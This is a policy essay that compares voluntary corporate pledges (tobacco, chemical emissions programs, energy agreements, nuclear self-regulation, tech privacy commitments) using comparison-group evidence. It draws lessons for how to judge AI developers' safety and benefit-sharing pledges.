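Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) dealt with the first problem in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* by following the same pupils from 2000 to 2002. Of the 34,740 pupils who began, 16,327 completed all three surveys. The table compares pupils who often saw each campaign with similar pupils who rarely or never did. Each row excludes pupils to whom the outcome already applied at the start.

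| Outcome by the third survey | Often saw "truth" | Often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to smoke soon | odds 52% lower | odds 76% higher |
| Had smoked in the past month | odds 25% lower | no significant difference |
| Had smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | odds 27% lower | no significant difference |

The Philip Morris campaign doesn't seem to have prevented smoking. The evidence that it encouraged smoking is mixed. Pupils who saw it often were more likely to expect to smoke, but they were no more likely to start. Among pupils at low risk of smoking, the campaign was associated with stronger antismoking attitudes on three of the questions.

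The evidence for "truth" also has a weakness. The study began as an experiment in which some communities received extra "truth" advertising, but this barely changed how many pupils remembered the campaign, and smoking did not differ significantly between these communities and the others. The results in the table therefore depend on comparing pupils who remembered the advertisements with pupils who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

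Philip Morris could still truthfully say that it had paid for a national antismoking campaign and that two thirds of teenagers remembered it. Neither fact shows how many of those teenagers would have smoked without the campaign, which is what the delivery test would measure.

### The settlement of 1998

In the 1990s the states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, much of it paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In November 1998, 46 states settled. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the states agreed to drop their suits and the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years.

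The companies also accepted new limits on marketing. According to *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities*, Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, stopped paying for product placement and gave up cartoon billboards, stadium advertisements, brand-sponsored concerts, branded merchandise and free samples.

Unlike the earlier promises, this commitment was credible. The companies had signed a contract with governments that could take them to court, and the amounts they owed did not depend on their goodwill. When the federal government sued the companies, their lawyers argued that the agreement had changed the industry so much that there was "no likelihood of future RICO violations", referring to the racketeering law. Kessler ruled against them.

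The states could spend the money on almost anything, and most of it did not go to reducing smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that tracks the budgets, estimated that in fiscal year 2024 the states would collect about $26 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes. They planned to spend less than 3% of that on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit.

State legislators can reasonably defend spending their share of the settlement on roads or schools. The lawsuits were about medical bills that taxpayers had already paid, so the states were arguably just repaying themselves. The settlement probably also reduced smoking regardless of how states spent the money. Gottlieb and colleagues note that successful lawsuits raise the price of cigarettes and that higher prices reduce smoking, especially among the young. But the agreement did not require the states to run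 antismoking programs, so anyone who had expected $206 billion of them would have been badly disappointed, and no court could make the states provide them.

The settlement did set aside part of the money for a specific purpose. It created the American Legacy Foundation to reduce tobacco use, and the foundation ran the "truth" campaign. After 2003, the companies that signed had to keep funding the foundation's public education work only if they still held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Their share soon fell below that as they lost sales to cheaper rivals. Davis and colleagues report that by 2009, funding for "truth" had fallen by more than half from its 2001 peak.

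Even if Anthropic made its promise of 5% of its shares legally binding, the public would still not know what the money was for. The lesson from the tobacco companies' promises is that a binding pledge needs a named use, a recipient with a duty to carry it out, and conditions that the company is likely to meet.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Tobacco companies hid what they knew. The government alleged that they had also agreed to limit their own biological research to avoid producing evidence against themselves. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, publish tests of their models' dangerous abilities, and several of their executives have warned for years that AI could do enormous harm. It would be unfair to infer from the tobacco record that AI developers are lying about the risks.

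AI companies' openness about the dangers of AI does not settle the matter, because a warning that AI is extremely powerful may also attract customers and investors, whereas telling the truth about cigarettes could only hurt sales. A company can also be frank about the dangers of AI in general and much less frank about a fault in a model it is currently selling. Courts had to force tobacco companies to release their files before the public learned what executives knew, and no court has yet forced an AI company to release files on that scale.

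Cigarettes also differ from AI in that they bring the public very little benefit, so a law that cut smoking too much would have done little damage. A law that slowed AI too much could delay new medicines or make useful tools more expensive. Stopping a bad AI law could therefore serve the public, an argument the tobacco industry could hardly make.

Tobacco is also an extreme case, which is partly why people remember it. A federal court found that the companies had committed fraud, so anyone who judged all voluntary promises by theirs would expect too little of other industries.

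Some of the record would look the same even if the companies had been honest. Congress could have left control of advertising to a sincere industry in 1965 and still regretted it by 1969. If the companies had paid the states out of remorse, legislators would have been just as free to spend the money on roads.

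## Chemicals and energy: what measurement shows

Since 1987, large American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Some of the companies that own them promised to pollute less, and others made no promise. Researchers can compare the two groups' emissions to find out what a pledge changed, so the chemical industry is a good place to learn how to apply the delivery test.

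### Why a kept promise proves so little

Suppose a chemical company promises in 1990 to cut its emissions by 30% within five years, and cuts them by 35%. It has kept its promise, but if its emissions were already falling by 7% a year before 1990, five more years at that pace would have cut them by 30% anyway.

New laws, better equipment and rising prices for raw materials also reduce pollution at companies that did not sign the promise. If those companies cut their emissions by 33% over the same five years, the promise might explain only 2 of the 35 percentage points.

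Even this comparison can mislead, because companies choose whether to sign. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment can promise a cut it was going to make anyway, which will make the program look more effective than it is. A company with a terrible record may sign to protect its reputation, and if its plants are unusually hard to clean up, the program will look worse than it is. Economists call this self-selection, and they can't tell in advance which way it will bias the results.

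Researchers deal with these problems by building a comparison group of similar companies or plants that did not sign. The simplest way is to match each signatory's plant with a non-signatory's plant of similar size that makes similar products. Another method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's rate of improvement changes. If signatories speed up from 5% a year to 8% while everyone else speeds up from 2% to 5%, both groups have gained 3 points, so the method attributes no effect to the promise, even though the signatories were ahead throughout.

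A third method uses what economists call an instrument, something that pushes a company to sign but has no direct effect on the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining a voluntary program costs the whole company less, but the pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana get cleaner when their owners face pressure elsewhere, the program is a plausible reason.

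The same reasoning applies to a benefit-sharing pledge. Suppose an AI company gives nonprofits $80 million worth of free access to its models this year, and that amount is growing by 10% a year. If the company promises $500 million of free access over the next five years, it can beat that target without changing anything, because it is already on course to give $537 million.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

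In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the program's ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

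Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

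Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies could be compared this way, because most members joined at the start and stayed. King and Lenox were cautious about saying the program did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

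Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A member could truthfully have advertised its share of that fall as an achievement of Responsible Care. But King and Lenox found that after 1990 members improved no faster than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. The program may have prompted companies outside it to improve by drawing attention to them, a benefit that comparing members with non-members would miss.

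Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied the same question with more years of data and with instruments like the one in the Dow example. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of that decline.

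The raw figures alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. In an earlier draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by only 2.6% at other plants. The gap disappeared once they accounted for differences between members and other companies. There were many such differences, including how much of a company's pollution was subject to new federal rules that would have forced cuts anyway.

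#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists also found evidence that membership improved safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they used matching instead of instrumental variables, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year.

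One program could reduce accidents and raise pollution, likely because companies took the advice that also served them and neglected the rest. An explosion destroys the company's own property, injures its own workers and puts the whole industry in the news, whereas lawful emissions from a chimney mostly harm other people. If that explanation is right, it is a reason to check each part of a pledge separately. An AI developer might do excellent work on preventing the theft of its models, because theft would cost it a lot of money, and do much less about harms to other people.

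#### What members got out of it

The program also benefited its members in ways that had little to do with pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem, whether or not it changes the problem. Membership also gave a company some protection, since after an accident it could say it had been following accepted practice.

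Regulators may also have been less strict with members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied workplace safety inspections that officials plan in advance, regardless of a plant's recent performance. Members had fewer of these inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspecting members less often makes sense for an inspector with limited time only if the inspector knows that members are more careful, and on pollution they were not.

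None of this shows that Responsible Care kept new laws away. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the law covered 13% of the program's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The program may have delayed or weakened some of those laws, but it didn't stop them.

### What outside auditors changed

When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research, a defender of Responsible Care replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, and that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognized the program as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. The industry eventually agreed to independent checks. From 2005, outside auditors had to certify every member, with all audits due by the end of 2007.

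*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants. It found no discernible effect from the third-party audits. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

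The best explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with a well-run system and modest goals. There was also less left to gain by then, because the law had come to require most of what the program did.

The same question applies to the outside audits that AI developers often mention in their safety pledges. Confirming that a company has a process for deciding whether a model is safe does not show that the model is safe. Such an audit is still useful, because a company without any process is unlikely to decide well. But a pledge to submit to audits is worth much more if the company states what result would count as a failure and what it would do in response.

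### The 33/50 program

In 1991, the EPA's 33/50 program invited companies to cut their emissions of 17 dangerous chemicals. It was named for its targets, national cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It was the agency's first voluntary program, and many others followed. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 federal voluntary initiatives after 1988.

Joining was easy. Companies set their own goals, and some made no numerical commitments. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that companies faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out. Those that joined received a certificate and a mention in the agency's reports. Innes and Sam record that the agency also promised that joining would not affect how it enforced the law.

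The program succeeded by its own measure. The EPA (1999) reported in its final record that the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. By 1995, the 1,294 companies that joined had cut their emissions of the 17 chemicals by 64%, compared with 40% for companies that did not join.

The first problem with these figures is the starting date. The agency measured cuts from 1988, three years before it sent out the invitations. More than a quarter of the national reduction by 1995 had already happened by 1990. The agency's figures for each group make it possible to separate the years before the program from the years during it:

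| Average fall in emissions of the 17 chemicals | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 | Gain in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year | 3.8 points |
| Companies that stayed out | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year | 4.9 points |

Before the program existed, the companies that later joined were already cutting their emissions three times as fast as the others. Both groups then sped up, and the companies that stayed out sped up slightly more. On this rough calculation, the program explains none of the difference between the two groups. It could still have caused part of the cuts in both, since companies that never joined could use the EPA's published advice on cleaner production.

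Other laws also make it harder to tell how much the program achieved. The United States was phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and companies knew that the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 would bring stricter rules on the program's chemicals. The treaty does not explain all the cuts, since the EPA's final record shows that emissions of the other 15 chemicals also fell by half between 1988 and 1995. But the program did not necessarily cause those cuts either. In 1994, while it was still running, Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed* that most of the reductions reported so far could not readily be credited to the program, because many occurred before it began or came from companies that were not taking part.

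Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 levels, 186 missed their goals. They had promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, all of it before 1991. Over the program's five years, their emissions rose by about 1%. These failures aren't visible in the national figures because the other 593 companies cut far more than they had promised.

#### Why two good studies disagreed

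In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that, after allowing for self-selection, joining the program led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Joining also reduced companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they were spending real money, although it raised their expected long-run profits.

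Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied companies in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the fall in emissions to a trend independent of the program. (The two Khannas, Madhu and Neha, are different economists.)

*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) traces the disagreement to differences in method. The later study covered more industries and more years. It also accounted for cuts companies had made before the program and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. After these adjustments, the effect disappeared. The lesson is the same as in the table above, although other researchers who allowed for yearly changes still found an effect.

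Bi and Khanna also noticed that earlier researchers had miscounted participants, because the EPA treated a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants had signed up. In their data, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those had made a commitment. Comparing individual plants, Bi and Khanna found that emissions fell 35% faster at those that took part. Nearly all of this difference came from plants that joined in the first year. Plants that joined later did no better than plants that never joined. In the published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), Bi and Khanna again found that participants cut their emissions significantly faster.

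In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna also looked at individual plants and found no significant effect. But they compared enrolled plants with unenrolled plants owned by participating companies. If a company was cutting pollution at all its plants to keep its promise, that comparison would hide the program's effect.

The choice of companies matters as much as the choice of method. Among the publicly traded companies in the 2011 study, participants cut their emissions by 42.4% from 1991 to 1995 and non-participants by 43.6%. Among all the companies that the EPA had invited, participants cut theirs by 41.8% and non-participants by 30.4%. Accurate figures could therefore be used to defend or criticize the program, depending on which companies were included.

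33/50 probably led some early joiners to cut more than they otherwise would have. The program's total effect was much smaller than the headline figure and may have been close to zero. Economists can't determine that effect with confidence even with reports from more than 20,000 plants, so there is little reason to expect a confident answer about a pledge that only a handful of AI developers have made.

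### Promises to save energy and cut carbon

Companies can avoid scrutiny less easily over toxic chemicals than over carbon dioxide. A toxic leak harms people nearby, who may complain, whereas the harm from carbon dioxide is spread over the whole world. In the 1990s, the only practical way for most companies to emit less carbon dioxide was to burn less fuel, which they already had a financial reason to do.

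Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited case studies of voluntary programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarized the results in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*. The estimated effects ranged from zero to 28%, the figure for the 33/50 program. Every energy program had an effect of less than 10%, typically about 5%.

The weakest programs had almost no effect. Companies that joined Climate Wise, an EPA program to reduce greenhouse gases, used about as much fuel as similar companies that did not join. They used slightly more electricity for a time, but after two years researchers could find no effect. In Germany, industry associations promised in 1995 to cut fuel use by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and they met most of their targets five years early. Researchers had enough historical data to check one industry, cement, and found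 that its fuel efficiency had improved at about the same pace as in the previous two decades, so the early success mostly showed that the targets were easy.

Denmark gave companies a much stronger incentive to keep their promises. It taxed carbon dioxide and rebated nearly 100% of the tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement to save energy. These companies had to complete a verified energy audit and carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. A company that failed to do so had to repay the whole rebate. Even so, the agreements reduced energy use by only 2% to 8%, and the upper figure comes from a study of very few companies.

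Morgenstern and Pizer found that strong incentives had a larger effect on how many companies joined than on how much each one did. Doubling the number of participants still doubles the total benefit, even if each improves by only 5%. But they could not recommend voluntary programs to a government that wants a major change in behavior. A legislator might reasonably accept a pledge in place of a law that would achieve 5%, but should be much more reluctant if the law would achieve 50%.

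#### Early and late joiners

American electricity companies made similar promises in the 1990s under Climate Challenge, a program they ran with the US Department of Energy. Each company agreed to limit its greenhouse gas emissions in ways it chose itself. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary Behavior by Electric Utilities*, found no sign that joining led companies to make larger cuts in their carbon dioxide emissions.

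Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, grouped the companies by when they joined. Participants overall did no better than non-participants, but early joiners cut their emissions more than non-participants did. Late joiners got the same public credit for much less effort. Bi and Khanna found the same pattern in the 33/50 program.

This could happen because the most eager companies join first, or because a program's reputation becomes valuable only after the first members have earned it, and later members can then share it without having helped to earn it. Either way, legislators should be wary of judging an industry's pledge by its first signatory, because the first AI company keeping its promise is only weak evidence that the fourth or fifth company to copy the wording will do the same.

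#### The European carmakers

In 1998, while the European Commission was considering a law, Europe's carmakers promised it that the average new car they sold in the European Union would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, down from about 185 grams in 1995. The promise was unusually clear, and anyone could check it against official test results.

The carmakers missed their target, and the average new car still emitted about 154 grams in 2008. By then the Commission had given up on the voluntary approach, and in 2009 the European Union adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, which it phased in by 2015. A carmaker that missed its target by a wide margin had to pay up to €95 for each extra gram on each car it sold. The average new car met the limit in 2013, two years early.

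Emissions fell by about 31 grams in the 13 years before the law and by about 27 grams in the next five. But the law deserves the same skepticism as the promise, because fuel prices, national car taxes and a recession also affected which cars people bought, and carmakers had become better at doing well in laboratory tests without saving as much fuel on the road. Still, the carmakers' experience shows the value of a precise promise. Theirs contained a number and a date, so everyone could see that it had failed, and the Commission could act on that.

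A vaguer promise might have protected the industry for longer. Even so, Europe waited about a decade for the law, and that kind of delay harms the public even when a pledge visibly fails.

### An industry body with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators have a better reputation for self-regulation than chemical companies. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit and grade each plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers whose own businesses would suffer from another accident.

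INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

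King and Lenox list other reasons INPO may have worked better than Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and they competed less because the government regulated the price of electricity. A plant manager could share a safety improvement without helping a rival take customers. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later article from the Tuck School of Business, King argued that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation.

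Frontier AI also has few companies, and an accident at one of them could hurt them all. But they compete hard for customers, staff and investors, and no American agency can close a frontier developer the way the commission can close a reactor. Anyone who cites INPO as a model for AI should explain what would take the commission's place.

The evidence for INPO is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company usually joins such a program at the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Nuclear safety may have improved because of INPO, because of stricter government rules after Three Mile Island, or because operators had seen how much an accident could cost.

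AI has the same problem, since most frontier developers have made similar safety pledges. Researchers have scored how well the companies kept them, but those scores don't show whether a company would have done the same without a pledge. The best available comparison is often with the company's own past. A promise probably changed little if the company had begun the practice years earlier. The case for the promise is much stronger if the company began the practice a month after promising it and rivals that promised nothing never followed.

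Legislators could make companies' promises easier to check by requiring companies to report the basic facts. Researchers could study Responsible Care and 33/50 only because federal law had forced every large plant to disclose its emissions, including plants whose owners had promised nothing. Figures that companies volunteer are less reliable. Vidovic and Khanna cite research by Kim and Lyon, which found that companies' voluntary reports to the US government on their greenhouse gas reductions were biased in the companies' favor. A law requiring every frontier developer to report its safety tests or its gifts would let outsiders check who tested or gave more, though it would not oblige anyone to do so.

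### Chad's oil money

The cases above mostly concern promises not to do harm, but Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, made a promise that looks more like a benefit-sharing pledge. Oil companies wanted to build a pipeline from its oil fields to the coast of Cameroon, and the World Bank agreed to support the project if the money helped the poor. In 1999, before any oil flowed, Chad passed a law that put 10% of its direct oil revenue into a fund for future generations and most of the rest into priorities such as health, education and rural development.

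On paper, this was far stronger than most corporate pledges. It was a law that fixed percentages, specified how the money would be used, and set up an oversight committee. The World Bank could also suspend its loans if the government broke the agreement.

Oil exports began in 2003. At the end of 2005, Chad's parliament abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the list of priorities on which the government could spend oil money. The World Bank suspended its loans, and the two sides reached a compromise in 2006. In 2008 Chad repaid what it owed for the project, and the World Bank withdrew.

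This is a clear example of the commitment problem. The World Bank had the most power over Chad before the pipeline was built, when Chad needed its support. Once oil was flowing and prices were high, Chad could afford to lose the loans.

A government facing rebels has more urgent reasons to break a promise than a profitable company does. Although a company cannot change the law, it can often change its own charter or the terms of its own fund. The 1998 tobacco settlement held up better partly because the companies that owed the money could not change its terms on their own.

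### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases. Threats and sanctions seem to help, but they do not guarantee large improvements. The Danish companies faced a large penalty and still saved only a few percent. Monitoring helps only if someone measures the result that the public cares about, as the audits of Responsible Care show. INPO, which combined inspections with a powerful regulator, received the most favorable verdict, but it is the one case without a comparison group.

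| Case | Threat | Monitoring | Sanction | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before outside audits | Public anger and possible new laws after Bhopal | Companies graded themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pollution 15.9% higher than at similar plants, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care with outside audits | The law already covered most of the program | Auditors checked management systems | Expulsion | No detectable change in pollution or accidents |
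| 33/50 | Stricter clean-air rules on the way | Compulsory public reports from each plant | None | Disputed, with the best evidence of an effect among early joiners |
| Climate Wise | Weak | Companies' own progress reports | None | Little or no effect, and none after two years |
| Climate Challenge | Possible limits on carbon dioxide | Companies' own reports | None | No overall effect, although early joiners cut more |
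| Danish energy agreements | A carbon dioxide tax | Verified energy audits | Repayment of the whole tax rebate | Savings of 2% to 8% |
| European carmakers | A binding European limit | Official test results | None until the law of 2009 | About 154 grams in 2008, against a promised 140 |
| INPO | A regulator that can close plants | Inspections and grades from an industry body | Pressure from other executives, and referral to the regulator | Judged highly successful, but with no comparison group |
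| Chad's oil revenue law | Loss of World Bank support | An oversight committee and the World Bank | Suspension of loans | Parliament rewrote the law about two years after exports began |

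## Technology companies' promises on privacy, access and shares

Google and Meta made large public promises long before they became frontier AI developers, and other internet companies promised to protect people's privacy or sell them cheap broadband. Few of these promises produced data as good as the chemical industry's emissions reports, but they are more like the AI companies' promises than the chemical industry's were. The closest precedents for Anthropic's 5% are the shares that Google and Mark Zuckerberg promised.

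### A privacy law that never came

In the late 1990s, advertising networks such as DoubleClick placed banner ads on thousands of unrelated websites and used cookies, small files on a visitor's computer, to follow people from one site to the next. Most people did not know these companies existed. According to *Privacy Online*, a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a 1999 survey found that only 10% of websites posted disclosures that touched on all four basic protections: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. The FTC still advised Congress that year to give self-regulation more time.

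In November 1999 eight advertising networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative, which would write a privacy code for the industry. They were trying to avoid new federal rules, according to *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The networks negotiated the code with government staff. The World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* quotes a later statement from privacy groups, who complained that they could not keep copies of the documents under discussion.

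The networks agreed to have websites tell visitors about the profiling and let them opt out. They promised not to build profiles from sensitive medical or financial data about identifiable people, and they accepted outside checks on their compliance. In July 2000 the FTC called this a "solid self-regulatory scheme" but still asked Congress for a law. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) explains that these networks accounted for over 90% of the industry, but only a law could bind the rest, along with new companies and any network that dropped out. The commission wanted the law to include a safe harbor, under which a company that followed an approved code would count as obeying the law.

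Commissioner Swindle dissented. He pointed out that his colleagues could not say who the other 10% were, and he feared that companies would stop writing codes if they faced a law even after writing a good one.

Swindle's view prevailed after the 2000 election. In October 2001 the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too early to write a privacy law and promised to spend more on enforcing existing laws. Congress did not pass the law the commission had requested. Membership of the initiative then shrank, partly because the dot-com crash had put several networks out of business. It recovered only when the commission returned to the subject several years later.

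The election seems to have done more than the code to defeat the law, though the timing test can't separate the two influences. The commission read the code closely when it was new and still wanted legislation, and it changed its mind only under a new president and a new chairman. But the code did give opponents of a law something to cite, as Swindle's dissent shows.

### "Do Not Track"

The industry made a second privacy promise in February 2012, on the day the White House proposed a consumer privacy bill of rights. By then browsers could send websites a signal, called Do Not Track, that asked them not to follow the user. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of trade associations, promised that its members would honor such a signal by the end of the year.

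The two sides had not agreed on what "track" meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting the data, while advertisers were mainly offering to stop using it to choose ads. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal unless the user turned it off. The alliance told its members they could ignore a signal that Microsoft had turned on for users. It had a fair point, since its promise covered only users who had made the choice themselves. But the dispute also gave it a way out of a promise that was about to become expensive, because advertisers could lose much more money if every Microsoft user sent the signal than if only a few people did.

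The alliance left the talks on a common standard in 2013. When the standards body closed its working group in 2019, most websites still ignored the signal.

### Why the sites with a seal were worse

A website could also reassure visitors by displaying a privacy seal. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged sites a fee and certified that they met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman checked whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one.

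He looked up about 515,000 of the most popular websites in SiteAdvisor, a service that downloaded programs from sites to check for spyware and gave them single-use email addresses to see which ones led to spam. According to Livingston, a technology columnist, SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of all the sites as bad, compared with 5.4% of the 874 sites with a TRUSTe seal.

By these figures, about 47 certified sites were bad, compared with about 22 expected at the average rate. Bad sites were roughly 2.2 times as likely as good ones to carry the seal.

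Economists call the cause adverse selection. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a site with something to hide gains a lot. Unless the issuer checks carefully enough to reject dishonest sites, they will buy seals to look honest. Edelman suspected that TRUSTe had a reason to be lenient, since it depended on fees from the sites it judged and would lose renewals by being strict.

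BBBOnline, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, had stricter requirements. According to the trade publication Datamation, 3 of its 284 sites were bad, or 1.1%. The average rate would have produced about 7, so the difference could be due to chance.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Another possible defense is that Edelman measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, and a site can accurately describe a policy that most visitors would hate. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe's defense became harder to accept in 2014, when it settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to make.

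The same selection could happen among AI companies with any safety certificate that a developer pays for and can easily get. Developers with the worst reputations would gain the most from such a certificate.

### Comcast's cheap broadband and Facebook's assurance

The cable company Comcast gave regulators assurances while seeking approval to take over NBCUniversal. It got permission in January 2011, on the condition that it offer broadband for $9.95 a month to families whose children qualified for free school lunches. The Federal Communications Commission required it to keep the offer running for three years.

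Comcast kept this promise. In 2014, a few weeks after announcing a bid for Time Warner Cable that needed approval from the same regulators, it extended the program indefinitely. The bid failed in 2015, but Comcast kept the program and later opened it to other low-income households.

Families were slow to join at first. By early 2014 about 300,000 of the roughly 2.6 million families that qualified had joined, and critics complained that Comcast turned away those with unpaid bills. But the program probably did some good. The economist George Zuo compared people who qualified with people who didn't, inside and outside Comcast's territory, before and after the launch. He estimated that the program raised employment among those who qualified by 0.9 percentage points.

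The regulators may still have gained less than they thought. Comcast's chief lobbyist, David Cohen, later told the Washington Post that the program was ready in 2009 but he held it back because it would appeal to the commission's chairman. Poor families therefore got cheap broadband about two years late, and Comcast got credit in the merger review for something it already planned to do. On the delivery test, the condition helped mainly by guaranteeing the price and a three-year term.

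Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. European regulators wanted to know whether Facebook would combine the two companies' user data. Facebook said it had no reliable way to match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically, and the regulators approved the deal without conditions.

In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that Facebook could link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The European Commission concluded that this matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook employees had known it. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million. Facebook said its errors had been unintentional.

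The fine was about 0.6% of what Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and the approval stood. The Commission fined Facebook for giving misleading information, not for breaking a promise, because the approval contained no promise about data. If the Commission had written "Facebook will not link the accounts" into its decision, as the American regulators did with the $9.95 price, Facebook would have needed the Commission's permission to link them.

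### When a code becomes the draft of a law

In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. They promised to label political ads, keep public archives of them and close fake accounts. The European Commission had warned that it might propose a law if the results were unsatisfactory.

The companies did disappoint the European Commission, which complained in a 2020 review that each reported its work in its own way, so nobody could compare them. A stricter code followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and common measures of progress. That year the EU also adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, keep archives of all their ads and pay for yearly independent audits. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

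Since July 2025 the code has been part of the act's compliance system. Companies can still decline to join, but auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments, and a platform can use the code to show that it is reducing the risks.

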